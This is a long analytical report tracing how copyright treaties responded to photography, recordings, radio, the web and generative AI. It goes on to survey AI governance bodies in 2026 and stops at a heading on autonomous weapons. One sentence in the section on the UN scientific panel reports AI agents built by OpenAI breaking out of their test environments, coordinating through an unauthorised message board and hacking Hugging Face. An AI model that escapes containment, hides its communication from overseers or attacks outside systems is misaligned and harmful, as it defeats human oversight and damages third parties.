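| Entry into force | WIPO Copyright Treaty | 2002 | 11 |

The table measures the delay from the start of the public web. Companies had sold access to searchable texts over computer networks since the 1970s, so an earlier starting point would make the delay much longer. The Copyright Treaty never uses the word "internet", but its description of on-demand access plainly covers it.

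The Copyright Treaty needed thirty ratifications to take effect. The thirtieth, from Gabon, came in December 2001, and the treaty took effect on 6 March 2002. The Dutch Treaty Database's *WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT) (1996)* shows that none of the first thirty countries was in western Europe. Fourteen had been communist until about 1990, eleven were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and the others were Burkina Faso, Gabon, Indonesia, Japan and the United States.

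The European Union wanted to put the treaties into its own law first and then ratify together with its members. The European Commission's proposal to approve both treaties, *Legal provisions of COM(1998)249* (1998), linked them to a planned copyright directive. The EU adopted the directive in 2001, but several members were late in applying it. The EU and most of its older members ratified the treaties on 14 December 2009. The ratifications took effect on 14 March 2010, more than thirteen years after the conference.

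China joined the Copyright Treaty in 2007, Russia in 2008, Canada in 2014 and India in 2018. The treaty has 119 parties, counting the Bahamas, for which it took effect on 11 October 2026. Brazil has never joined, and South Africa signed in 1997 but has not ratified.

### National laws that went further

President Clinton sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1997, according to *Senate Executive Report 105-25*. Congress implemented them in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998, and the European Union followed with Directive 2001/29. Both laws contain rules that the Copyright Treaty does not require.

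| Subject | Copyright Treaty | American act of 1998 | EU directive of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a lock | Duty limited to locks against unlawful acts | Ban on breaking locks that control access, even for many lawful uses | Ban applies even if the later use is lawful, with help for users of some exceptions |
| Tools for breaking locks | Not mentioned | Ban on making and selling them | Ban on making and selling them |
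| Temporary copies | Not mentioned | No general rule | Count as reproduction, with a compulsory exception for technical copies |

Under the American ban, a federal court in New York ordered a hackers' magazine in 2000 to stop distributing a program that unlocked films on DVD. Some people wanted the program for lawful purposes, such as playing discs they had bought on computers without approved software, but the court held that this was no defence for distributing it. The act lets the Librarian of Congress exempt certain uses every three years, but the exemptions cover breaking a lock, not selling tools for doing so.

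Congress could have complied with the treaty through a milder law. A rival bill from Representatives Rick Boucher and Tom Campbell would have penalised people for breaking a lock only if they did it to infringe copyright. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to a House committee urging it to reject the administration's bill as a threat to fair use, encryption, security and privacy. The film and music industries preferred the broader ban because it let them stop a tool before thousands of people used it, without having to prove what each person did.

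The European directive was also stricter about exceptions than the treaty. Member states could choose only from a list of about twenty, whereas the agreed statement in Geneva allowed states to create new ones. The directive adopted much of the article on temporary copies that the conference had rejected, but it addressed the providers' main objection by making the exception for technical copies compulsory.

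### Why platform liability stayed national

The Copyright Treaty sets out which uses need the author's permission, but not who is liable when someone posts a work without it. WIPO's draft "strongly emphasized" that liability was a matter for national law. Under an agreed statement, providing physical facilities for a communication does not in itself amount to communication, so a telephone company does not infringe merely because a pirated song passes through its cables.

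Legal traditions differed on when one person is responsible for another's infringement, and the industries concerned had not agreed. In March 1998, The Art Newspaper's *WIPO treatises take the Berne copyright convention into the digital age* reported that telecommunications companies and internet providers still wanted laws to protect them when they innocently carried infringing material.

Online service providers got laws limiting their liability in the United States in 1998 and in the European Union in 2000. Under the American act, a website that hosts users' material generally avoids damages if it does not know of an infringement and removes the material promptly after a complaint. The Geneva conference would probably have failed if it had insisted on a common liability rule, since even Congress could not agree on one in 1996.

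### Flexible rules or a way around Congress

Officials presented the treaties as a timely success. Lehman called them "the cornerstone of international economic law" for the coming century. According to Third World Network, the prevailing view among delegates was more modest. They thought governments knew too little about digital technology to write detailed worldwide rules, so they should agree on principles and leave room for national law. One participant from a developing country expected harmonisation to follow gradually as states tried different solutions.

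Samuelson told The New York Times that the administration had tried to get around Congress. Jessica Litman, another American copyright scholar, argued similarly in *Digital Copyright* (2001) that officials took proposals to Geneva that were in trouble at home, then told Congress that the resulting treaties required legislation. Ruth Okediji, who studies copyright and development, objects more broadly that international copyright treaties make authors' rights compulsory but leave most exceptions optional, so developing countries take on duties without assured access to works.

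The critics' account of American motives is convincing. The administration released the White Paper in Geneva before Congress had considered it and asked for an international conference within little more than a year. This was a forum shift away from a national legislature. It partly worked, because Congress banned breaking digital locks two years after the earlier bill had failed.

But the treaties were much weaker than the American proposals. Samuelson concluded in 1997 that the final Copyright Treaty was closer to traditional American copyright principles than the administration's original proposals were. The treaty did not require the strictest parts of the 1998 act, which Congress adopted after lobbying by the film and music industries. From 2003, the United States wrote similar rules into trade agreements with countries such as Singapore and Australia, which then lost much of the flexibility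 won in Geneva.

The treaties were finished quickly partly because of luck. A committee was already meeting when the web appeared, so it could take up the subject without first persuading governments to start negotiations. Vague wording then helped delegates finish on time, and it has let national laws change since. In 2019, for example, the European Union made large video-sharing and similar platforms directly responsible for works that their users upload, unless the platforms meet certain conditions. It did not need to ask the other parties to amend the treaty.

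## Generative AI in the copyright negotiations

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and video after training on very large collections of existing works. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 artists were suing AI companies in American courts for copying their pictures without permission. Governments have since discussed generative AI and copyright at WIPO, but by December 2026 they had not begun negotiating a treaty on the subject.

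The talks have concentrated on whether developers need permission to train AI on a work. A separate question, on which the Berne Convention has no express rule, is whether a picture or text made by AI can itself have copyright. A similar argument arose in the nineteenth century over photographs, because they were made with a machine.

### Which copies the Berne Convention covers

Article 9(1) of the 1971 text gives authors the exclusive right to authorise the reproduction of their works "in any manner or form". A company that trains a language model on a novel may copy the book at several stages. It downloads the novel and stores it in a dataset. During training, its computers load passages into memory, and the model predicts each word from the words before it. Software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its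 output. The finished model usually cannot reproduce the whole novel, but it may reproduce passages that appeared often in the data.

The stored copy is the easiest to classify, because the statement adopted with the WIPO Copyright Treaty treats digital storage of a work as reproduction. Delegates in 1996 left open whether temporary copies in memory also count as reproduction. Courts disagree about whether the finished model counts as a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could output almost word for word. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them.

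Article 9 probably covers most training, because storing a copy of a work is enough. Some lawyers argue that training falls outside copyright because nobody reads the copies, but Article 9 doesn't require that anyone read them. A country that wants to allow training without permission therefore needs an exception.

### Can an exception pass the three-step test?

The three-step test limits exceptions to "certain special cases". In the dispute over music in American bars, the WTO panel took this to mean that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow. An exception for AI training could cover nearly every published work, but its supporters can argue that it is still narrow because it allows copying for only one purpose.

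It is harder to show that an exception would not conflict with the normal exploitation of works. The panel considered markets likely to become important as well as existing ones. News agencies and publishers have sold training licences to AI companies since 2023, so an exception could deprive them of income. Defenders of free training call this argument circular, because companies buy licences partly to avoid lawsuits and would buy fewer if the law clearly allowed training.

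Paying authors helps an exception meet the test's last condition, that it must not unreasonably harm them, but payment does not remove a conflict with normal exploitation.

No WTO panel has applied the test to AI training. The test's effect on fair use, the American doctrine that lets courts excuse some unlicensed uses case by case, is also unsettled. *Analysis of Agenda Items for WIPO SCCR 48* reports that a recent WIPO guide to the copyright treaties treats general exceptions of this kind as violating the test. The African Group has proposed a provision on "balanced" interpretation of the test, which could help counter that view.

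### How far national answers differ

| Place | Can a developer train without permission? | Can the owner refuse? | Must the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, with lawful access to the work | Yes, except to research bodies | Only if it needs a licence |
| United States | If a court finds fair use | Only if the use is not fair | Only if the use is not fair |
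| India (proposal) | Yes, with lawful access to the work | No | Yes |

Japan amended its copyright act in 2018 to allow uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in a work. The exception covers most AI training, though probably not training intended to reproduce an author's protected expression.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital content, unless the owner has opted out. According to the law firm Jones Day, a July 2025 study for the European Parliament concluded that large-scale AI training goes far beyond this exception. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise but wants standard, machine-readable ways to declare it. He acknowledges that no rule can maximize the benefit to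 both developers and copyright owners.

The opt-out may also conflict with the Berne Convention's ban on formalities. Critics argue that a machine-readable notice is a formality if authors must add it to keep a right. Supporters reply that authors have copyright without the notice, and that the notice only limits an exception. This reply is only partly convincing, because Article 5(2) bans formalities for exercising rights as well as for having them. Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) mentions the first AI copyright case before the EU's Court of Justice, a Hungarian publisher's dispute with Google.

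Under American law, whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use depends on the facts of each case. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after the first ruling, another judge in the same court decided in Meta's favour but warned that training without permission would often be unlawful, because AI could flood the market with competing works. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits that month.

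India may choose a compulsory licence. Chronicle India's *First Part of Working Paper on AI-Copyright Interface* reports that the country's industry department published a working paper in December 2025, based on an eight-member committee's work. The committee proposed letting developers use any work to which they had lawful access, in return for royalties. This resembles the compulsory licences for recorded music that the Berlin Act allowed in 1908. But Article 13 of the 1971 text now permits such licences only for recordings of music, so a licence for books or photographs would have to pass the three-step test.

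If a company copies a Belgian novel in Tokyo to train a model, the author can probably neither stop it nor claim payment. If the copying takes place in Dublin, she can stop it by opting out in time. If it takes place in San Francisco, she may have to sue to find out what her rights are. The company could also train the model in Tokyo and then offer it to customers in Brussels.

The EU's AI Act is meant to close that gap. Since August 2025 it has required developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. The act's preamble applies this duty wherever the training took place, but a preamble cannot create a duty by itself, so the duty's reach is open to dispute.

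### Discussion without negotiation at WIPO

WIPO's copyright committee, the SCCR, held an information session on generative AI in April 2024. At the next session, in 2025, WIPO's deputy director general, Sylvie Forbin, warned that countries were creating different legal frameworks, according to the International Publishers Association. The committee has held two more information sessions since then. At the most recent one, in May 2026, 13 speakers covered national policies, court cases and the creative industries in about four hours.

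In December 2025 the committee asked WIPO's secretariat to study how countries regulate AI training and how permission, enforcement and payment are currently handled. According to the chair's summary, the request implied no commitment to a wider work plan. Delegates agreed to set aside time for "substantial discussions" of the study at the committee's 49th session (SCCR 49), which ended on 4 December.

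It was still unclear on 5 December whether Gervais had presented the study there or how governments had responded.

WIPO has also created two forums outside the committee. In March 2026 it launched one of them, the AI Infrastructure Interchange, where creators, copyright owners and AI developers discuss technical tools, such as those for identifying works and managing licences. The International Publishers Association reported beforehand that the Interchange would not set policy or legal standards. Common technical standards could still make opt-outs and licences easier to use across borders.

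The Global Forum on IP and AI met in Geneva on 9 and 10 November 2026. Its programme included AI training, authorship and the protection of human characteristics such as a person's voice. WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, asked what intellectual property should protect in the age of AI, how the system could adapt faster, and how licensing and payment could work. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's report, *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战* (王, 2026), mentions no decisions. WIPO plans to hold the forum every year.

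### Who wants international rules

Latin American and Caribbean governments have pressed hardest for WIPO to do more. They want copyright in the digital environment to become a permanent item on the committee's agenda, and their work plan includes a guide to good practice on AI training. But they say in the plan that they are not seeking international legislation "for the time being". The committee could add the agenda item without the General Assembly's approval, so the main obstacle is opposition among the committee's own members.

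Indonesia has gone further, proposing in December 2025 a binding treaty on the governance of digital copyright royalties, mainly for sound recordings and audiovisual works. The treaty would cover payments from digital services in general, and AI training is not its main subject. By May 2026 Indonesia had recast the proposal as draft elements for a "possible International Instrument", dropping the words "legally binding" from the title. Reactions were still mixed, according to the International Publishers Association.

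The European Union has acted mainly through its own laws. Central European and Baltic states, many of them EU members, opposed a permanent agenda item in 2024. In a statement published by WIPO, they argued that the committee should first finish an existing item, such as the broadcasting treaty. At the same session, the United States urged the committee to encourage countries to join existing treaties and to leave local problems to national or regional solutions.

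Copyright owners generally want AI companies to pay for licences, and many oppose new exceptions. Brian Wafawarowa, a South African publisher, told the committee in May that a training exception could destroy his company's business, which now includes educational and legal technology. He said AI companies were already displacing established publishers. In October, IFRRO, the federation of organisations that license the copying of books and images, published a study of AI's legal and market effects, which included a survey of nearly 2,000 respondents (Albanese, 2026, *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues*).

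*Summary Report on “Copyright and AI” (SQ 295)* (Henry, 2025) summarises 39 reports from the national groups and members of AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property lawyers. A clear majority of the groups wanted countries to harmonise their rules on AI training, because AI systems cross borders. Countries might still disagree on what the rule should be. Japan, for example, would have to narrow its copyright exception to join a treaty that required permission or payment.

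The Berne Convention also makes some treaties easier to write than others. Under Article 20, a group of members could agree to give authors a right to payment when their works are used to train AI. They could also agree to make an exception compulsory if it passed the three-step test, much as the Marrakesh Treaty did for blind readers. But allowing an exception that failed the test would require revising the Convention, which one member could block.

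### The American appeal to the G20

On 2 September 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised the issue of AI training at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Reports differ on what he asked for. The headline of CNA's *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work* (2026) suggests he wanted countries to permit training, but the article begins with a call to "develop rules" on the use of copyrighted material. According to IANS's *US Commerce Secy Lutnick urges AI-IP balance at G20* (2026), he asked governments to determine how fair use and similar doctrines apply to AI, and said the answers would depend on each economy's circumstances.

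The ministers adopted a joint statement that covers intellectual property among other subjects. It favours existing rules for particular sectors over new requirements for AI, according to MeriTalk. Before the meeting, a White House official said that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026).

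The appeal comes closer to a strategy that Braithwaite and Drahos describe, in which a state pursues the same agenda in several organisations at once. American officials favoured national answers at WIPO in 2024 and at the G20 in 2026, under different presidents. This was not a forum shift like the move from WIPO to the GATT in the 1980s, because there was no treaty negotiation on AI training to move, and Lutnick did not propose one at the G20. The United States also continued to take part in WIPO's committee.

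The G20 could still influence later talks at WIPO. If its members adopted broad national copyright exceptions, they would have less reason to accept a treaty that restricted training. Most of the Latin American and Caribbean states that want WIPO to take up the subject do not belong to the G20.

### Four years after ChatGPT

If generative AI became widely available in 2022, four years had passed by the end of 2026 without a mention of it in any copyright treaty. That is still shorter than the delay for the web, which was five years, or for radio, recorded music and photography, which was eight or more. The delay for generative AI would be longer if counted from an earlier date, since developers were training language models on copied text before 2022.

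But the negotiations are less advanced than those on the internet were at the same point. In 1995, four years after the web opened to the public, WIPO's experts were already working on a new copyright treaty. Governments are now at the study stage, with no draft treaty and no mandate to negotiate one. To match the five years that a treaty took after the web opened, they would have to sign one by the end of 2027.

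The date of the first binding duty depends on whether one reads Article 9 of the Berne Convention as covering copying for training. If it does, members bound by the 1971 text already owed foreign authors some protection when ChatGPT appeared, and there was no delay. But the extent of that duty depends on the three-step test, which governments interpret differently. They have not agreed on what full protection would require, so no treaty that provides it has entered into force.

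## What the copyright cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the technologies from the earlier sections. The number in brackets is the number of years since the technology arrived. The "in force" column gives the year the treaty providing full protection took effect. Recorded music has two rows because composers got their rights through the Berne Convention, while performers and record producers needed treaties of their own.

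| Technology | Arrived | First mention | First binding duty | Full protection | In force | Forum | Main holdout | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photography | 1839 | 1886 (47) | 1908 (69) | 1996 (157) | 2002 (163) | Berne Union, then WIPO | United States, until 1989 | Revisions, then supplementary treaty |
| Recorded music: composers | 1877 | 1886 (9) | 1908 (31) | Not reached | – | Berne Union | United States, until 1989 | Revision |
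| Recorded music: performers and producers | 1877 | 1961 (84) | 1961 (84) | Not reached | – | ILO, Unesco and Berne Union, then WIPO | United States, still outside the 1961 treaty | Supplementary treaties |
| Radio: authors | 1920 | 1928 (8) | 1928 (8) | Not reached | – | Berne Union | United States, until 1989 | Revision |
| The web: authors | 1991 | 1996 (5) | 1996 (5) | 1996 (5) | 2002 (11) | WIPO | Brazil | Supplementary treaty |
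| The web: broadcasters | 1991 | None | None | None | – | WIPO | No treaty yet | Draft supplementary treaty |
| Generative AI | 2022 | None | Disputed | None | – | WIPO | No treaty yet | None proposed on training |

Composers of recorded music and authors whose works are broadcast lack full protection because a state may still allow their work to be used without their consent, as long as they are paid. Performers and record producers are worse off, since a state may refuse them any payment when a radio station plays their records.

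### Which delays became shorter

The delay between a technology's appearance and the first binding duty to authors fell from 69 years for photography to five for the web. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the Berne Convention did not exist for the first 47 years of photography or the first nine of recorded sound. Counted from 1886, photographers and composers both waited 22 years, until the Berlin conference.

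Luck also shortened the two quickest cases, because governments had already planned both negotiations for other reasons. The Rome conference dealt with radio in 1928 only because it met ten years late. The web opened to the public in August 1991, and WIPO's experts were already due to start discussing a protocol to the Convention that November.

Copyright treaties have taken longer over time to come into force after governments agree on them. The Berlin Act took 22 months, and the Rome, Brussels and Paris Acts each took a little over three years. The WIPO Copyright Treaty took more than five years and the Beijing Treaty almost eight. Those two needed thirty ratifications, which lengthened the wait but also meant they started with at least thirty parties, whereas the copyright articles of the Paris Act started with seven.

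The proposed broadcasters' treaty is the worst fit for the pattern of shorter delays. Talks began at WIPO in 1997, a year after governments adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty there. Twenty-nine years later there is still no broadcasters' treaty, so neither the period nor the forum can explain why governments adopted one and not the other.

Who receives the new right matters more. In 1908, 1928 and 1996, negotiators extended the rights of authors, whom the Convention already protected, to a new way of using their works. Performers, record producers and broadcasters wanted rights of their own, which threatened the income or control of people who already had rights. Performers and producers waited 84 years after the phonograph, and broadcasters 41 years after the start of regular radio, until the Rome Convention of 1961 gave them their first rights. Negotiators never adopted the treaty drafted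 in 1996 for companies that compile databases.

Photographers were somewhere in between. They asked to be recognized as authors, and governments disagreed for decades about whether someone who operates a machine is an author.

### Who gained from a change of forum

Parties that moved a negotiation to another organisation usually gained from it. Record companies disliked the International Labour Organization, where musicians' unions had a vote, and got a more favourable draft after the work moved to the Berne Union's secretariat. The United States got a copyright treaty through Unesco that closely matched its own law. Exporters of books, films and medicines got enforceable rules by moving negotiations to the trade talks.

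The new forum also needed something to offer the states it had to persuade. Unesco offered the United States easier terms, but this produced a treaty with lower standards. The trade talks offered developing countries access to export markets, and in return those countries accepted stricter rules that they had resisted at WIPO.

ACTA is the exception. Its supporters moved negotiations outside both WIPO and the World Trade Organization, but only Japan ratified the treaty. The new forum did not include their opponents, so they could not bargain with the countries whose conduct they most wanted to change.

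Changing forums was not always necessary. Blind people's organisations and developing countries won the Marrakesh Treaty in WIPO's copyright committee, four years after proposing it there.

### What brought holdouts in

The United States joined the Berne Convention when its exporters needed better protection abroad and its alternatives to membership had begun to fail. Retaliation under the 1914 Protocol had achieved almost nothing. The Soviet Union promised to join as part of a trade agreement, and Russia later joined.

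China fits the American pattern worst, because it joined while it was still mainly an importer of copyright works. The United States had threatened tariffs on China's other exports. Joining served an economic interest in both cases, but China's interest was outside copyright.

States that left the Union provide another test. WIPO's centenary history names six: Haiti, Montenegro, Liberia, Indonesia, Syria and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso). All six are members again, according to WIPO's official membership list, *Convention de Berne pour la protection des œuvres littéraires et artistiques* (2025). Trade law may help explain why Indonesia rejoined in 1997, two years after entering the World Trade Organization (WTO), and why Haiti rejoined in January 1996, the same month it entered the WTO. It cannot explain why Liberia returned in 1989, before the WTO existed, or why Syria, which has never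 been a WTO member, returned in 2004.

Upper Volta left the Berne Union in 1970, between the Stockholm and Paris conferences, and rejoined in 1976 under the Paris Act. Ricketson maintains that the dispute over developing countries drove no member out. Arpad Bogsch's centenary history gives no reason for the departure, but the dates cast some doubt on Ricketson's claim.

The United States has still not joined the Rome Convention of 1961. It has had little need to, because later treaties on recordings suited its law better.

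### Why new treaties replaced revision after 1971

After 1971, states used supplementary treaties to get around the obstacles to revising the Berne Convention, chiefly the unanimity rule, the larger membership and the split between rich and poor countries.

The Rome Convention fits the pattern least well, because governments wrote it in 1961, when they could still revise the Berne Convention. They used a separate treaty because authors' organisations wanted performers and record companies kept out of Berne. Supplementary treaties have therefore served both to protect Berne from new claimants and, later, to get round a veto on revising it.

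For about twenty years after 1971, before supplementary treaties took over from revision, WIPO dealt with photocopying, computer programs, cable television and home taping mainly through expert meetings and advice to governments. Bogsch described this as finding solutions and encouraging governments to adopt them when a revision could not provide an immediate answer. Governments also adopted small treaties on typefaces in 1973 and on the double taxation of royalties in 1979, but neither has taken effect.

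Advice is quick to produce, but governments can ignore it. Exporters wanted obligations they could enforce, which was one reason they turned to the trade talks in the 1980s.

Ricketson adds that many more interest groups now take part in WIPO's debates. He welcomes their contribution but thinks it can slow progress "to a snail's pace". In December 2025 the copyright committee admitted ten more organisations as observers, including associations of songwriters and choreographers, according to WIPO's report to the General Assembly. The committee's agenda has also grown, and has included the rights of theatre directors since 2017.

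The later treaties have made revising the Berne Convention less useful. TRIPS and the WIPO Copyright Treaty both require compliance with the Convention's 1971 text, which they identify by date. If the Berne Union adopted a new Act, the obligations under those two treaties would stay the same until their own parties changed them.

### Did treaties only record what countries had already decided?

The copyright treaties may have codified what national laws and private licences had already settled, rather than causing change as the four patterns imply. If so, treaties should come quickly where national laws agree and slowly where they differ, and most states should have little to change in their laws when they join.

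Radio fits this explanation well, because many laws already gave authors control over public performance. The Marrakesh Treaty fits for the United States, which already allowed organisations to make accessible copies. The longer term for photographs also fits, because the European Community adopted it in 1993, three years before the WIPO Copyright Treaty.

Ricketson cites composers' rights over recordings, along with radio, as an idea that passed easily from national law into the Convention. The evidence for this is weaker for recordings. In 1901 the German parliament still exempted German gramophones from copyright, and both Germany and Britain passed their compulsory licence laws after the Berlin conference. The conference seems to have settled a question that national laws had left open.

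The explanation fails for TRIPS, which required many developing countries to make expensive changes to their laws. It also fails for the American rules on digital locks, because Congress banned breaking the locks only after the Geneva conference had created an obligation to protect them.

### Did exporters set the pace?

The timing of copyright treaties may have depended more on organised exporters than on technology. If so, treaties should be concluded when exporting industries agree on what they want, even if the technology is old, and stall when those industries are divided.

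TRIPS is the best evidence for this view. No new invention explains why it came in 1994, but film companies, publishers and drug makers had combined their campaigns in the 1980s. The 1996 Geneva conference also fits. It adopted a right over online access, which had broad support, and dropped the article on temporary copies, which divided American industries.

But exporters have also failed. France began asking for the protection of photographs in 1884 but did not get a binding duty to protect them until 24 years later. ACTA had the support of major exporting countries and never took effect. Publishers could not stop the Marrakesh Treaty, though they helped to narrow it.

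Broadcasters have campaigned for a new treaty since the 1990s and still do not have one. A powerful industry's support is not enough to secure a treaty when other governments can block the text and have nothing to gain by accepting it.

Exporters' organisation therefore better explains why many proposals arose than why they succeeded. Success seems to depend at least as much on how strong the opponents are and what supporters can offer them.

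### What happened to Berne's rivals

Loose early wording and letting members remain bound by older Acts appear to have helped the Berne Convention last. But studying one treaty that lasted cannot establish this, because treaties that faded may have had the same features. If they did, those features are not enough to make a treaty last.

The Universal Copyright Convention of 1952 was more flexible than the Berne Convention and included the United States from the beginning. It is still in force but has lost almost all its practical importance, because its parties also joined Berne, which takes precedence between them. Laos and Cambodia, two of its first parties, joined Berne in 2012 and 2022, according to WIPO's list.

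The copyright convention that American states signed in Buenos Aires in 1910 lost importance in a similar way. By 2000 all its parties belonged to the Berne Union. The Rome Convention of 1961 has survived, but its parties have never used its easier revision rule, so the rule has not helped the convention adapt.

Flexibility therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The Berne Convention was also lucky that TRIPS negotiators chose its text, rather than the Universal Copyright Convention's, as the basis for world trade rules. WIPO's list gives some idea of the effect. Fourteen states that had belonged to the Union since before 1971, including Belgium, Canada and Norway, accepted the copyright articles of the Paris Act only in 1995 or later. Once TRIPS required them to follow most of those articles, formal acceptance added fewer new obligations.

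Not all of Berne's later success was due to TRIPS. The Union had already grown from 77 members in 1988 to 109 on 31 December 1994, the day before TRIPS took effect. Some of the 73 states that have joined since then, such as North Korea and Tuvalu, do not belong to the World Trade Organization. TRIPS incorporated Berne's standards partly because exporters wanted high standards and the Convention already had them.

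The comparison covers too few cases to separate these causes, but it suggests that a flexible treaty also needs a reason for states to prefer it to the alternatives.

### Two kinds of durability

A treaty can last because its text remains in force, or because it still does the work that states created it to do.

Members of the Berne Convention have left its copyright articles unchanged for 55 years, while the longest earlier gap between revision conferences was twenty. This durability partly reflects paralysis. KEI calls the Convention "a frozen document", although Article 27 still provides for conferences to improve it. Ricketson considers this provision an obligation on members, but he thinks a revision is highly unlikely.

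He also explains why an old text can remain usable. Much of the Convention consists of what he calls "bendable boundaries", questions that it leaves to national law. Each country can largely decide how original a work must be, who counts as its author, which audiences are "the public" and when an internet provider is liable for its customers. The main "immovable obstacles" are the minimum terms of protection and the ban on formalities. A member could not, for example, interpret the Convention as allowing it to require registration for foreign books.

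The Convention still serves its original purpose. Foreign authors in 182 countries can claim protection without registering, and in most cases can use local courts on the same terms as local authors. It has done less well at the other tasks members gave it. The 1971 licences gave developing countries little practical help. Effective enforcement between states came instead from TRIPS, and is now weaker because the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has no judges. New rights for the internet came from the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which about a third of the Berne Union's members have not joined.

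Brazil is one of them. Suppose a Brazilian website posts a Belgian novel without permission. The Berne Convention covers the copy that the website makes, but gives the novelist no clear right to control whether the text is offered to readers online. National treatment gives the novelist that right in Brazil only if Brazilian law gives it to Brazilian authors. If it does, the Convention extends the protection to foreign authors without needing a revision for the internet.

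## International agreements on AI at the end of 2026

By December 2026 governments had written one treaty that regulates the use of AI, and it was not yet in force. China had launched a new international organisation, the United Nations had set up two bodies, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these arrangements limits the development of advanced AI, and neither do the copyright talks at WIPO.

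### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Each party must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems and offer remedies to people whose rights those systems violate.

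Parties have more freedom in how they regulate private companies. They must address the risks that companies create, either by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by taking other suitable measures (Article 3). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the choices so far. Norway will apply the chapters, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. If a private bank used AI to refuse loans, Norway would have to apply principles such as transparency and equal treatment to the bank, while Ukraine could address the risk in another way that served the convention's purpose.

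Article 3 also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A party would therefore probably have no duty to regulate the training of a powerful new model before its release.

The convention has 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By late October only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified, including at least three Council members (Article 30). The European Union is not a Council member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention is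 not yet in force, although some websites describe it as such.

The United States signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it. China, India and Russia have not signed. A state that took no part in the drafting, such as China, can join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every party agrees to invite it (Article 31).

An amendment to the AI convention needs the approval of the Council's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party (Article 28), so one party can keep it from taking effect for all of them simply by not accepting it. In the Berne Union, by contrast, a member that dislikes a new Act can let it pass and keep the old text.

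### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a forum for governments, neither of which can impose duties on states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year mandate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead it. They have declined to recommend policies because they think doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

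In September 2026 the panel published details of a serious incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 UN members. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). In written submissions before the session, governments prioritized building developing countries' skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first.

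The session produced an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs, not a treaty. The next session, the last under the Dialogue's present mandate, is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China. The General Assembly can extend or change both bodies by passing another resolution.

The American government wants to keep such talks from producing common rules. At the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes China as taking the opposite position there.

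### Organisations led by China and the United States

Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization a year earlier. It is independent of the United Nations. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy.

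WAICO is meant mainly to help developing countries with training, infrastructure and access to computing power. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, according to Caixin Global (2026). None of these promises restricts what a member may build. It is unclear from reports of the launch when the founding agreement takes effect or how members can amend it.

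*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views of WAICO. Some observers see it as an attempt to set standards, and make other countries dependent on China, before the United Nations can agree on anything binding. Others see it as a possible partner for a UN fund that would pay for similar work. Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference where China presented the organisation, thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. The commitments made so far support the second view, but there is little evidence yet about standards.

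The United States launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. After a summit in Washington in June 2026, the declaration had 24 signatories, including the European Union. The G7 group of rich democracies runs a voluntary reporting framework for AI, but its leaders did not mention the framework in their texts that month.

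### Autonomous weapons

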